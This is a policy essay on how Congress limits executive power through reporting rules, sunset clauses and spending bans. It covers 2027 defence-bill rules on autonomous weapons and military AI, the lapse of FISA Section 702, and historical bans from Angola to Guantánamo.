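Most US laws on autonomous weapons require the Pentagon to report to Congress. Under the 2024 NDAA, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires notice of waivers under the directive. If the Pentagon rewrote the directive in secret or skipped the senior review of a new drone, those committees should find out, though the public might not.

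These laws do not stop the Pentagon from doing any of the things it must report. Section 1061 lets the Pentagon decide what counts as an urgent military need. Members of Congress who object to a waiver would have to pass a law, cut the programme's funding or complain in public about a weapon that may be classified. Reporting requirements are also easy to repeal, because few people defend them. The U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has a section titled "Repeals of existing reporting requirements".

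The 2025 act also contains the statement on nuclear weapons, which reads more like a limit. It sets an American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Courts normally cannot enforce a statement of policy, and this one carries no penalty. Congress also did not define a positive human action. An officer who turned a key after software had chosen the target and the moment would arguably satisfy the statement. A president who wanted more automation might face awkward questions from Congress but would not have to repeal anything.

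### The Senate committee's text for 2027

The bills for 2027 would go much further. On 10 June 2026, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the NDAA by 18 votes to 9. Liang reports that its rules on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted them even though Trump had just ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its own policy with speed in mind, which suggests that some Republicans wanted firmer rules.

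Its clearest limit is a ban on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. The ban would replace the 2025 act's "should not" with a prohibition that a later president could not revoke alone. AI could still help choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed to ban in a separate bill.

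For other weapons, the committee kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control if it fails. The weapon must give them enough data to monitor it and must keep records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. These requirements would make it harder to claim that a commander had exercised judgment merely by launching a drone.

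The committee would also write the directive's senior review into law. A defence secretary can now abolish that review by reissuing the directive, but under the new law would need Congress to abolish it. Some of the other wording is less secure. For example, weapons would have to comply with "Department of Defense policy", which the department can change at any time. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it aimed to regulate autonomous weapons without holding them back.

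### The House version

The House committee's bill leaves more to the Pentagon. Section 1513, described in JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), directs the department to update its own policies, including Directive 3000.09. The section covers more systems than the directive does, extending to AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about the use of force. That description fits Maven, targeting software that mostly falls outside the directive today.

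But a defence secretary could comply with section 1513's instruction to update policy by issuing looser rules for both weapons and targeting software. Trump has already ordered an update of the directive, so the Pentagon has to do that part regardless of the House bill. The House bill also proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk. That makes incident reporting one of the ideas most likely to survive negotiations with the Senate.

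### The Kelly and Schiff bills

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, got parts of his bill into the Senate committee's text, including a requirement that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). His original bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), shows how qualifying phrases can weaken a rule. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability to understand a weapon's situation, supervise or stop the weapon, and make sure it complies with the law. But its design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several of them only "when appropriate given system design". A contractor could build a drone without a radio link and argue that supervision in flight is not appropriate for that design.

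Kelly's rule on certification is firmer. The Pentagon could not field a weapon that selects and attacks targets without supervision until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had certified it. Testers would first have to subject the weapon to jamming, false signals and other interference, and they would have to retest it after any significant software update. This would give a veto to the testing office, which Hegseth has cut by half. Kelly set no minimum staff for the office, so a secretary could respond by cutting it further, although a smaller office might delay the weapons he wanted.

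The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democratic Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025". The date matters because Hegseth gave "Responsible AI" a new meaning a year later. A defence secretary could still publish new principles but could not make them the legal standard. The interrogation law lacks this protection because it adopts later editions of the manual.

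Schiff's proposal also covers semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or prioritize targets. It would forbid a drone that lost contact with its operators from choosing new targets on its own. This strict rule would make autonomous drones less useful to armed forces, because one of the main reasons they want such drones is that jamming can cut off contact with operators. Schiff would also make a named officer accountable for each attack or type of attack. But he defined that officer as the highest-ranking one in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who may be a general with no part in the decision to fire.

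### Domestic surveillance in the 2027 bills

The drafts are weaker on surveillance. Liang found the Senate committee's text less specific about protecting people inside the country than the rival proposals from Democratic senators. Kelly's original bill has no clause on domestic surveillance, so the comparison can only be with the others, including those by Schiff and by Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. If the final act follows the committee's text, the law would partly match Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, but the company's limit on mass surveillance would still depend mostly on older statutes.

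A general instruction to respect privacy or obey the law would do little to change this. To cover Amodei's example, Congress would have to restrict either buying Americans' records or analyzing them. The Pentagon accepted a restriction on purchased data in its March 2026 contract with OpenAI, which suggests that the military can work with such wording.

### Where the 2027 act stands

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), and attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. A Senate vote to begin debating its own version had failed 50–46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported that Democrats blocked it because of Trump's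 handling of the war with Iran. This delayed AI rules that senior Democrats had written.

In September the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, expected that negotiators might work from the Senate committee's bill without a full Senate vote (POGO, 2026). A month later, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House bill with the committee's text. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), was still urging Congress to include limits on AI in the bill. An unfinished bill in December is not unusual. Congress has enacted the NDAA an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October, and in 2025 negotiators did not release their agreement until 8 December.

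Much can change in those negotiations. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that Congress did not set up a formal conference committee for the 2022, 2023, 2025 or 2026 acts. Instead, leaders of the two armed services committees agreed on a text. Even their agreement may not protect a provision. Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson removed fertility coverage for military families after both chambers and the negotiators had approved it. The Senate's AI rules have passed only a committee, so they are easier to drop.

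### The new Congress

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, so their committee chairs will control the first drafts of new bills from January. Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, would be in line to lead it. He could put the same rules on weapons into the bill for 2028, and Democrats could add a stronger clause on surveillance. If an act for 2027 passes before January with only the House's instruction to update policy, the new Congress could replace that instruction with actual requirements.

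Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Democrats would need Republican votes to override him, and under current Senate rules they would probably need some just to bring a bill to a vote. Putting the limits in the NDAA makes a veto harder, because Trump would have to reject a whole year of defence policy to stop them. He did that in December 2020, when he vetoed the act for 2021, partly because it required the Army to rename bases that honoured Confederate officers. Congress overrode him by 322–87 and 81–13. The Congressional Research Service lists five other defence bills that presidents have vetoed since the 1970s. Each time, Congress passed a revised bill instead of overriding the veto, so a determined president can often get a provision removed.

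Republican support would also matter after a limit became law. The McCain–Feinstein amendment had the votes of 32 Republicans, which made its repeal unlikely even when their party won the White House and both chambers in 2016. A limit on AI that passed almost entirely with Democratic votes would have the same legal force, but the next Republican majority would have an obvious target for repeal and could do it in a few lines of a later defence act.

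## Surveillance laws that expire unless renewed

When Congress gives the government a power that expires, the people who want to keep it must find a majority every few years, and may have to accept new restrictions to get one. A sunset date on a limit has the opposite effect, because the limit's supporters must find the majority while its opponents only have to wait for it to expire.

Most sunset clauses in American surveillance law apply to government powers. The best-documented example is Section 702 of FISA, which Congress created in 2008, renewed three times and allowed to lapse on 12 June 2026. It let intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. This included their communications with Americans, and the FBI could search its share of the results for a particular American.

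The 2024 renewal also set an expiry date for a limit on surveillance. It required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), this requirement was due to end by 20 April 2026. Unless Congress moved the date in a later extension, the requirement expired without a vote, more than seven weeks before the power it was meant to check.

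### From 2007 to 2018

After newspapers exposed George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance programme in 2005, his administration asked the surveillance court to approve it. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes what followed. In January 2007 the court approved the programme as a whole, but in May it insisted on judging each target itself. The administration told Congress that this had created an "intelligence gap". In August Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorize surveillance of people abroad for up to a year at a time. The act was set to expire after 180 days.

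| Law | President | House and Senate majorities | House vote | Senate vote | Original expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect America Act, August 2007 | Bush | Democratic, Democratic | 227–183 | 60–28 | February 2008 |
| FISA Amendments Act, July 2008 | Bush | Democratic, Democratic | 293–129 | 69–28 | December 2012 |
| Renewal, December 2012 | Obama | Republican, Democratic | 301–118 | 73–23 | December 2017 |
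| Renewal, January 2018 | Trump | Republican, Republican | 256–164 | 65–34 | December 2023 |
| Renewal, April 2024 | Biden | Republican, Democratic | 273–147 | 60–34 | April 2026 |

The Protect America Act lapsed in February 2008, after a 15-day extension. House Democrats had refused to pass a Senate bill giving legal immunity to phone companies that had helped with Bush's earlier programme. The FISA Amendments Act gave the companies immunity that July and created Section 702. It also tightened the rules. The surveillance court had to approve the procedures for choosing targets and handling Americans' data every year, and agencies needed a court order to target an American abroad. Until then, Americans abroad had relied mainly on Executive Order 12333 for protection.

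In 2012 Congress renewed the section for five years without adding any limits. The Senate voted 52–43 against an amendment by Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, that would have made the agencies report on how many Americans' communications they had collected.

By the next deadline, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had made the programme famous, and Congress added limits when it renewed the law in January 2018. The National Security Agency had stopped "abouts" collection, which takes in messages that merely mention a target, in 2017. It could now restart this only with the court's approval and, except in emergencies, 30 days' notice to Congress. The FBI also had to get a court order before reading the results of some searches for Americans in ordinary criminal investigations.

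That second limit did very little. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* for 2022, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), shows that the FBI obtained no such orders in the two years to November 2022, though reviewers found six cases in which it should have. According to ODNI, the agents did not realize their searches belonged to criminal investigations. The requirement covered so few searches that even perfect compliance would have changed little.

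### The tied vote of 2024

Critics of Section 702 mainly wanted a warrant requirement for searches for information about Americans. They argued that the government was using a law about foreigners to read Americans' messages without going to a judge. Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, replied that agents usually run these searches early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence for a warrant.

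On 12 April 2024 the House voted 212–212 on an amendment to require a warrant for searching Section 702 data for Americans' communications, and the tie defeated it. 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats voted for the amendment, and 86 Republicans and 126 Democrats voted against it. A week later the Senate rejected a similar amendment by 42 votes to 50. Both parties were so divided that knowing which one controlled Congress would not have helped much in predicting the result.

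The law that passed, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, added many smaller limits. FBI agents had to record their reasons for each search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. They needed the deputy director's approval to search for a politician or journalist. The act banned abouts collection and, with narrow exceptions, searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. In a fact sheet defending the act, House Intelligence Committee Democrats counted more than 50 reforms and noted that 71 percent of House Democrats had voted for it.

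The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that many of these rules already existed as FBI policy. Writing them into law prevented a new FBI director from dropping them alone. But the FBI dropped a rule that the act left out. Before 2024, agents needed a lawyer's approval for searches connected with academics, and the FBI ended this requirement after the act passed because the act did not list academics among the sensitive categories.

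Congress loosened other rules in the same act. Section 702 had applied to phone, internet and cloud companies and others that handle communications directly. The act expanded the definition of a covered provider to include any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The new definition probably covers data centre owners, and perhaps firms that maintain office networks. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the change covered a "dizzying range" of companies and organizations. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow the definition, but Congress had not done so when the section lapsed.

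The act also allowed surveillance aimed at international drug trafficking and let agencies search the data to vet foreigners travelling to the United States. The Brennan Center concluded that the act expanded surveillance more than it restrained it. That seems fair about the collection of data, but the new rules did limit FBI searches.

### How candidates changed position in office

In October 2007, Barack Obama's presidential campaign said he would support a filibuster of any bill giving the phone companies immunity. In July 2008, after securing the Democratic nomination, he voted for a bill that granted it. In 2012, as president, he signed a renewal that left the law unchanged.

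Donald Trump changed sides more often. On the morning of the House vote in January 2018, he suggested that his opponents had used the law to spy on his campaign, then wrote within two hours that the country needed it. He signed the renewal eight days later. In April 2024, while out of office, he urged Republicans to "Kill FISA" days before the House vote (JURIST, *Controversy and Change*, 2024). His allies forced House leaders to cut the proposed renewal from five years to two so that he could influence the next one if he won. As that deadline approached, his White House asked for an extension without new restrictions (Nextgov/FCW, *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, 2026).

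Other politicians also became more supportive of the programme as they gained responsibility for it. Mike Johnson had favoured a warrant requirement as a member of the House Judiciary Committee. As Speaker, he voted against it in the 212–212 tie, saying that classified briefings had shown him why the programme was necessary. In 2020, as a Democratic congresswoman, Tulsi Gabbard introduced a bill to repeal Section 702, but she endorsed the section in January 2025 while seeking confirmation as Trump's director of national intelligence.

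The briefings may have persuaded them. Presidents and their appointees also get blamed for attacks that surveillance might have prevented, and they trust themselves with powers they feared in their opponents' hands. Either way, a candidate's promise to restrain surveillance is weak evidence of what they will do in office. The same is probably true of promises about military AI.

### The lapse of June 2026

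Attempts at a long renewal failed in the spring, so Congress moved the expiry date from 20 April to 30 April, and then to 12 June. It missed the June deadline after the House voted 198–218 against a last attempt to prevent the lapse. *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a separate dispute at the time over who should run the intelligence agencies until a permanent director took over. Republicans held the White House and both chambers, but could not agree among themselves or win enough Democratic votes.

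The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the lapse automatically ended all of Title VII, the part of FISA that contains Section 702. Title VII also included the 2008 requirement for a court order to target an American abroad, so that limit expired along with the surveillance power. For new surveillance carried out overseas, these Americans apparently depend once more on Executive Order 12333, which requires only the attorney general's approval and which a president can change.

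### Why collection continued

The government continued almost all Section 702 surveillance after 12 June because the program runs on yearly certifications. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification describing the kind of intelligence they want, such as information on international terrorism. They attach rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the results. The surveillance court checks these rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, then approves them or orders corrections. After approval, the government can direct companies to hand over the communications of particular targets for up to a year. The court does not approve the targets individually. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025.

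Under the transition rules Congress wrote in 2008, any certification or directive in force when the section lapses remains in force until its own expiry date. The court approved the latest certification on 17 March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. The American Prospect (2026) notes that the public learned of the approval only because the *New York Times* reported it in April.

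Some members of Congress worried that companies would refuse to cooperate once the law had lapsed. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that some people on all sides of the debate expected such refusals to fail in the end. There is good precedent for that view. After the Protect America Act lapsed in 2008, the surveillance court held that a directive issued under it was still binding on Yahoo, which was resisting it. The law also still protects companies that comply from customer lawsuits.

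The legal position will change in March 2027 if Congress does nothing before then. The government would generally need an ordinary FISA order for each target to collect communications inside the United States. It could not realistically get orders for hundreds of thousands of people, and it could not show probable cause for many of them.

Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for alternatives and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order would conflict with FISA's "exclusive means" clause if it covered electronic surveillance inside the country. But FISA does not cover everything that agencies can collect overseas, so an order might replace some of the lost intelligence. The request shows how a president might respond to losing a power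 that the agencies consider essential.

### The attempt to renew it through the defence act

In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore Section 702. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Politico that supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence act (NDAA) before the new Congress meets in January. Congress had already used the defence act for 2024 to extend Section 702 by the four months that led to the tied vote. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024) lists that act among the laws that had amended Title VII.

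The November election gave supporters of Section 702 a reason to renew it quickly. Jim Himes, a defender of the section and the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, expected "a very different 702" if Congress waited until early 2027, and wanted to renew it before then (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). According to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026), civil liberties groups asked Congress to keep renewal out of the NDAA and other must-pass bills. They want a warrant requirement and an end to the government's purchases of Americans' data. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, found no decision on whether the NDAA would include Section 702.

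If it does not, the new Democratic majorities will be in a stronger position than under a permanent law, which they could not change over Trump's veto without Republican votes. Now that the section has lapsed, Trump needs them to pass a bill to keep the programme running. If he vetoed one that contained a warrant requirement, the agencies would lose the programme in March. Democrats would still have to agree among themselves, and in 2024 most House Democrats who voted on a warrant requirement opposed it.

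### Section 215 and Americans' phone records

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001, let the FBI ask the surveillance court for an order to obtain "any tangible things" relevant to an investigation of terrorism or spying. Congress set it to expire in December 2005 but renewed it several times, including in 2010 and 2011 without new limits. From 2006 the government relied on a secret interpretation of the section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, including the numbers and times but not the conversations. Snowden revealed this in June 2013.

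The next deadline was 1 June 2015. Republicans controlled both chambers, and Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, wanted to renew the section unchanged. In early May a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the section had never authorized bulk collection. The House then voted 338 to 88 for the USA FREEDOM Act, which would end bulk collection. McConnell could not find enough votes for even a short extension, and the section lapsed for two days before the Senate passed the House bill 67 to 32. Obama signed it the same day.

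The National Security Agency stopped collecting phone records in bulk when Section 215 lapsed, but the new law let it resume for six months while it prepared a replacement. Bulk collection under the section ended permanently on 29 November 2015. Under the replacement, phone companies kept the records and the agency could request those linked to a particular number. The agency deleted three years of these records in 2018 because of technical problems, and it stopped using the system in early 2019.

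Section 215 lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal with some new safeguards by 278 votes to 136. In May the Senate passed a version with stronger safeguards by 80 votes to 16, after an amendment requiring a warrant for Americans' web browsing records won 59 of the 60 votes it needed. Trump then threatened a veto, citing the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, while his Justice Department objected that the Senate's safeguards went too far. House leaders withdrew the bill, and Congress never renewed the section.

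Because Congress did not renew the section, the law on business records went back to its text from before October 2001, which is considerably tighter. That text covers only businesses such as car rental firms, hotels and storage companies, and requires "specific and articulable facts" pointing to a foreign power or its agent. But the government could still use the broader version for investigations that had begun before the lapse. In 2025 it collected information on 268,369 accounts, phone numbers or other identifiers under business records orders, compared with 63,260 the year before, according to ODNI. Some of that collection may rest on the exception for earlier investigations, more than five years after the lapse.

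### Counting the FBI's searches

The number of FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data is the best available measure of whether the law's limits worked in practice. The FBI counts these searches over 12-month periods ending in November, and ODNI publishes the totals.

| Year to November | Every search | Different search terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
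| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

Under the original method, an agent who searched for the same email address ten times added ten to the total. Since the report for 2022, the FBI has counted the address once, and it recalculated the two earlier years in the same way. The figures of 3.4 million searches for 2021 and 7,413 for 2025 are not directly comparable, because the first uses the original method. Neither method counts people, because an agent may search for one person by name, passport number and several email addresses. The FBI also overcounts searches that it runs in batches, because it counts all 50 terms in a batch of 50 even if only one belongs to an American.

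One investigation into foreign hackers accounts for about 1.9 million of the searches in 2021, most of which were for possible victims. Even excluding those searches, the number of search terms fell by nearly 90 percent in 2022. The main reason was probably a software change. Until mid-2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in a search unless the agent excluded it, and afterwards agents had to choose to include it. The FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches. It made these changes under pressure from the surveillance court and the Justice Department, more than two years before Congress passed the 2024 act.

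The government uses the later figures to argue that a warrant requirement is unnecessary. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official summary, emphasizes the 94 percent drop from 2022 to 2025. Compliance also improved. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reported that reviewers had found 127 violations in 9,089 searches during the year after the act, many of them typing errors or missing paperwork. But the office considered one year too short to show that the improvement would last.

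Critics reply that nobody knows how many searches the FBI really ran in 2024 and 2025. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* describes a filter that let FBI agents choose a foreign target, see a list of the people in contact with that target and open their messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it did not count these uses or apply the new approval rules to them. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024, and the FBI disabled it only in early 2025. They could not reconstruct how agents had used it. The published figures for both years are therefore minimums, and the compliance rate covers only the searches the FBI recorded. The court objected to similar filters at other agencies when it approved the March 2026 certification. An AI model that summarized a target's messages could raise the same question of what counts as a search.

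Just Security argues that the lower numbers make a warrant requirement practical, since judges could handle a few thousand applications much more easily than 200,000. But some FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they worried that agents were now avoiding searches they ought to run, for fear of audits and discipline. The uncounted searches make the fall since 2023 uncertain, but the earlier and much larger fall is harder to dispute because it followed known changes to the software. The earlier fall is better evidence that internal controls reduced searches than that the 2024 act did.

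The change of president in January 2025 had no clear effect on the figures. Recorded searches rose by about a third that year, though part of the increase probably came from searches made to meet the government's duty to disclose evidence to criminal defendants. Under Trump, the FBI's deputy director, Dan Bongino, went further than the 2024 act by requiring a lawyer's approval for every search for an American. The FBI also moved that year to downgrade its internal audit office, whose head resigned.

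### What the deadlines achieved

Congress was most likely to tighten the limits at renewal after the public had learned how the government was using its powers. Few people knew how it was using Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 or Section 702 in 2012, and Congress renewed both without adding limits. It did add limits in 2008 after Bush's programme was exposed, in 2015 and 2018 after Snowden's disclosures, and in 2024 after the publication of court opinions about improper FBI searches. A deadline gave critics a chance to bargain, but they also needed evidence. That would be a problem for an expiry date on a military AI power, since much of the evidence about its use would be classified.

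Even then, Congress usually gave supporters of the surveillance something in return, such as immunity in 2008 and the wider definition of service providers in 2024. The critics' clearest gain was the end of bulk phone-record collection in 2015. A court had ruled against the programme, and its defenders could not pass an extension.

Expiry rarely stopped surveillance already under way. It did briefly in 2015, but in 2008, 2020 and 2026 transition rules kept at least part of the activity going. Congress chose to include those rules and could leave them out of a future sunset clause. Agencies would then have to stop on the day a power lapsed, and members of Congress might be more reluctant to let it lapse.

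Limits that expire on a set date don't have that protection. For example, the Pentagon has to report to Congress each year on lethal autonomous weapons only through 2029, so a president who takes office that January could be free of this requirement within about a year without asking Congress to end it.

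## Spending bans

Congress can also stop an activity by refusing to pay for it. A spending ban is usually a single sentence in a funding act, beginning "None of the funds". It works because agencies can do little without salaries, fuel or contracts. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has withheld face up to two years in prison under the Antideficiency Act, although prosecutors are not known to have charged anyone.

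In May 2011 the White House science office held talks with Chinese officials, although Congress had barred it from spending anything on bilateral dealings with China. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the office had broken the law, though it spent only about $3,500 on the talks. The Justice Department had advised that the ban interfered with the president's power over diplomacy, and nobody was punished.

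Most spending bans end with the fiscal year on 30 September, unless Congress adds a word such as "hereafter". If the next funding act is late and Congress passes a stopgap, the old bans normally continue along with the old funding. A ban that refers to money in "this Act" covers only the money in that law. The phrase "this or any other Act" extends the ban to money from other laws, but does not make it permanent.

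### Angola and Nicaragua

In 1975 the CIA was secretly arming two factions in Angola's civil war. That December the Senate voted 54–22 to bar the year's defence money from being used for anything in Angola except intelligence gathering. The House agreed in January, and President Ford, who opposed the ban, signed it in February 1976 as part of the defence funding act.

Dick Clark, a Democratic senator from Iowa, put a stricter version into an arms export law that June. The Clark amendment prohibited "assistance of any kind" that would help any group, directly or indirectly, to conduct military operations in Angola, unless Congress approved the aid in a new law. It had no expiry date, so it was a permanent law modelled on a spending ban.

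The amendment's permanence mattered when Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and asked Congress to repeal it. The new Republican majority in the Senate agreed, but the Democratic House did not. If the ban had needed renewing every year, the Senate could have tried to end it by leaving it out of the next funding act. Instead it lasted until 1985, when the Senate voted 63–34 and the House 236–185 to repeal it. Within months Reagan had approved covert aid to UNITA, one of the factions the CIA had armed ten years earlier. Critics later alleged that his administration had encouraged other countries to help UNITA during the ban, but the CIA's own supplies resumed only after repeal.

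The Boland amendments did less to restrain Reagan. Edward Boland, a Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to stop the CIA from supporting the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. In December 1982 the House voted 411–0 for his first amendment, which barred the CIA and the Pentagon from giving military support "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua". The administration said its purpose was to stop weapons reaching guerrillas in El Salvador, and kept supplying the contras.

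In October 1984, after the press revealed that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbours, Congress passed a much broader ban. It covered any spending that would support the contras' military operations, whatever its purpose. But it applied only to the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency or entity "involved in intelligence activities". The staff of the National Security Council took over the work, with Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North organizing arms deliveries. A lawyer for the president's Intelligence Oversight Board advised that the ban did not apply to the council. North also relied on money that Congress had never appropriated, including $32 million from Saudi Arabia and at least $3.8 million in profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

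The Iran–Contra affair became public in the autumn of 1986. By then Congress had changed its mind about the contras. The House had voted 221–209 in June for a $100 million package that included military aid, and Reagan signed it in October. The second Boland amendment had lasted about two years, with some loosening in 1985. Officials evaded it for most of that time, under the same president who had signed it. The amendment carried no criminal penalty of its own, so prosecutors mostly charged officials with deceiving Congress or obstructing its inquiries.

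### Total Information Awareness

One of those officials was John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser. An appeals court overturned his convictions in 1991, and in 2002 he returned to government to run a new office at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. His main project was Total Information Awareness (TIA), a system for finding terrorists by searching credit card, medical, travel and police records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, the research projects that could make up the system received $317 million from 2001 to 2003.

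Early in 2003 Congress demanded a detailed account of the programme by 20 May. The Pentagon's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) gave the programme a less alarming name, but critics were not satisfied. The Senate voted to end all funding, while the House would have allowed the system's use on people who were not American citizens. Nextgov's *DARPA seeks funding* (2003) reported that the Bush administration opposed the Senate's ban and that Pentagon officials were lobbying against it. In late July two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, who had led the opposition, and Byron Dorgan, revealed that Poindexter's office was also planning an online market for bets on terrorist attacks. Poindexter resigned in August. Congress cut off the money in September, as reported in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*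 (2003).

The text of the ban is in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). Section 8131 barred spending money from "this or any other Act" on TIA, on "any successor program" in any federal department, or on the individual components that DARPA had developed. Renaming the programme again would therefore not have avoided the ban. But the same section exempted a programme of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, which Congress described only in a classified annex.

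Observers noticed the exemption at once. Secrecy News' *TIA TERMINATED, BUT NIMD LIVES ON* (2003) noted that similar data-mining research would continue elsewhere in the government, and IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* warned that the programme "could breed many little TIAs". In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the programme's most important parts had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency's headquarters, under the code names Basketball and Topsail.

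Unlike North's operation, this was probably legal, because Congress had written the exemption itself. Congress allowed agencies to deploy the exempted tools only in military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. On paper, this condition protected Americans at home, but the public could not check whether agencies kept to it. The ban also covered only one fiscal year unless Congress repeated it. It closed Poindexter's office and ended the public programme, but some of the technology continued in secret.

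### Guantánamo

On his second day in office, in January 2009, Barack Obama ordered the military prison at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba to be closed within a year. His plans depended on moving some prisoners to the United States, and in June 2009 his administration brought one of them, Ahmed Ghailani, to New York for trial. In November 2010 a jury acquitted Ghailani of all but one of more than 280 charges. A few weeks later Congress, where Democrats still controlled both chambers, banned the Pentagon from spending money on further transfers to the United States. Obama objected but signed the ban in January 2011.

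Congress has renewed the ban every year since, under Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again, and with each party controlling each chamber at some point. The current wording, in the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 9495* (2026), the House bill for defence funding in 2027, forbids using money from "this or any other Act" to transfer or release into the United States "Khalid Sheikh Mohammed or any other detainee" whom the Pentagon has held at Guantánamo since June 2009. It exempts American citizens and members of the armed forces. Another section bars constructing or modifying any building in the country to house the detainees.

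No administration is known to have broken this ban. Trump did not want to, so his years in office are a weak test, but Obama and Biden both wanted to close the prison. In November 2015, when the White House would not rule out acting without Congress, Obama's attorney general, Loretta Lynch, testified that the law did not allow transfers to the United States. Obama sent detainees to other countries instead, reducing the number at Guantánamo from about 240 to 41. By the end of Biden's term, 15 remained.

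Obama was less careful with a related rule. In 2014 he exchanged five Taliban prisoners for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the funding act required for transfers abroad. GAO concluded that the Pentagon had spent $988,400 illegally. The administration argued that waiting would have endangered Bergdahl's life, and again nobody was punished. A president willing to accept the political consequences can therefore break a spending law, but Obama could not do it secretly, because the exchange was in the news the same day.

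### Why the Guantánamo ban held

| Ban | In force | What it prohibited | Would the public notice a breach? | Exception or loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
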